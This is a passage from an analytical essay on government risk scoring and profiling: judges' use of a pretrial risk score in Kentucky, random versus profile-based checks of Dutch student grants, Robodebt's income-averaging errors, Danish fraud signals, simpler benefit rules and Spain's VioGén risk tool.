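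The results were much weaker when real judges received a score and could ignore it. Megan Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) covers more than a million criminal cases in Kentucky, which began requiring judges to consider a risk score in 2011. Releases rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes also rose. The score had no effect on racial disparities once Stevenson accounted for regional trends. The study is better evidence about the effect of giving scores to judges than about how well a score predicts, though Amnesty International cites it as evidence that such tools achieve little.

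### Random checks, concrete facts and simpler rules

Random selection gives everyone the same chance of a check and implies nothing about the person selected, but it finds much less misuse. The table applies the detection rates for student grants to the 2,810 students whom DUO's staff chose in 2014. The comparison is rough because the rates do not all come from that year.

| 2,810 checks | Profile and staff | Random selection |
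|---|---:|---:|
| Irregular claims found | 790–1,100 | About 100 |
| Checks that find nothing | 1,710–2,020 | About 2,700 |
| Students with a non-European background checked | About 1,780 | About 620 |

Random selection leads to even more fruitless checks than profiling, so fruitless checks are not a reason to prefer it. The case for random checks is about equality and stigma, and it depends on making each check easy to bear. To find as many irregular claims as before through random selection, DUO would need about seven to eleven times as many checks. With home visits, this would be expensive and intrusive. Asking for a rental contract first, as DUO has now tried, makes random selection much more practical.

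Amnesty International argues that the cost of equal treatment does not excuse discrimination, and the EU Court of Justice has also rejected purely budgetary reasons for treating groups differently. These positions largely leave open whether profiling is justified when it finds more errors with the same number of checks, because its benefit is then not only financial.

Checks on concrete facts can have a high detection rate and give authorities a better reason for choosing someone. Amnesty International accepts such checks in principle, for instance when an employer and a taxpayer report different incomes, but wants authorities to test whether they burden some groups more than others. In the earlier hypothetical example, comparing claims with payslips found almost as many overpayments as the profile based on irregular hours, with a smaller gap between the groups.

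However, the comparison has to be correct. Australia's Robodebt scheme spread people's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what they had declared. Someone who earned A$26,000 in half a year and claimed benefits while out of work for the other half appeared to have hidden A$1,000 in each fortnight on benefits. People with irregular work were again the most exposed to such errors. The government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people.

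What counts as a concrete fact can also be unclear. Danish officials told Amnesty International that they treated an address with "far too many residents" for its size as a sign of fraud. The number of residents is a fact, but unlike a payslip showing undeclared income, it does not contradict anyone's claim. Large households are also more common among migrants. It is more useful to distinguish cases by whether the evidence contradicts a person's claim than by whether the authority used a model.

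Simpler benefit rules give people fewer opportunities to cheat or make mistakes, though they do not catch those who still do. In Sweden, employers now report absences directly, so the benefits agency has less reason to guess which parents' claims are wrong. If the Netherlands paid all students the same grant wherever they live, it would not need to check their addresses. But raising the grant by €200 a month for students living with their parents would cost €240 million a year for every 100,000 of them, and cutting it for everyone else would hurt students who do pay rent. Clearer forms and better help cost less, but they will not stop deliberate fraud.

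None of these alternatives works everywhere. Spain's police use VioGén, which scores a 35-item questionnaire to estimate whether a woman who has reported violence will be attacked again. The proposed ban would cover it, because it assesses the risk of reoffending. Police cannot reasonably decide by lot whom to protect, and waiting for proof of another attack would defeat the purpose. Under a ban, they would have to rely on officers' judgement or give everyone the same protection. VioGén has made terrible mistakes. In 2014, 15 women who had reported their attackers were killed, and the system had rated 14 of them as low or non-specific risk. Officers could raise the rating, but a study from that year found that they left it unchanged in 95 percent of cases. Judging whether a ban would make women safer requires knowing how officers would have rated the same cases without the score.
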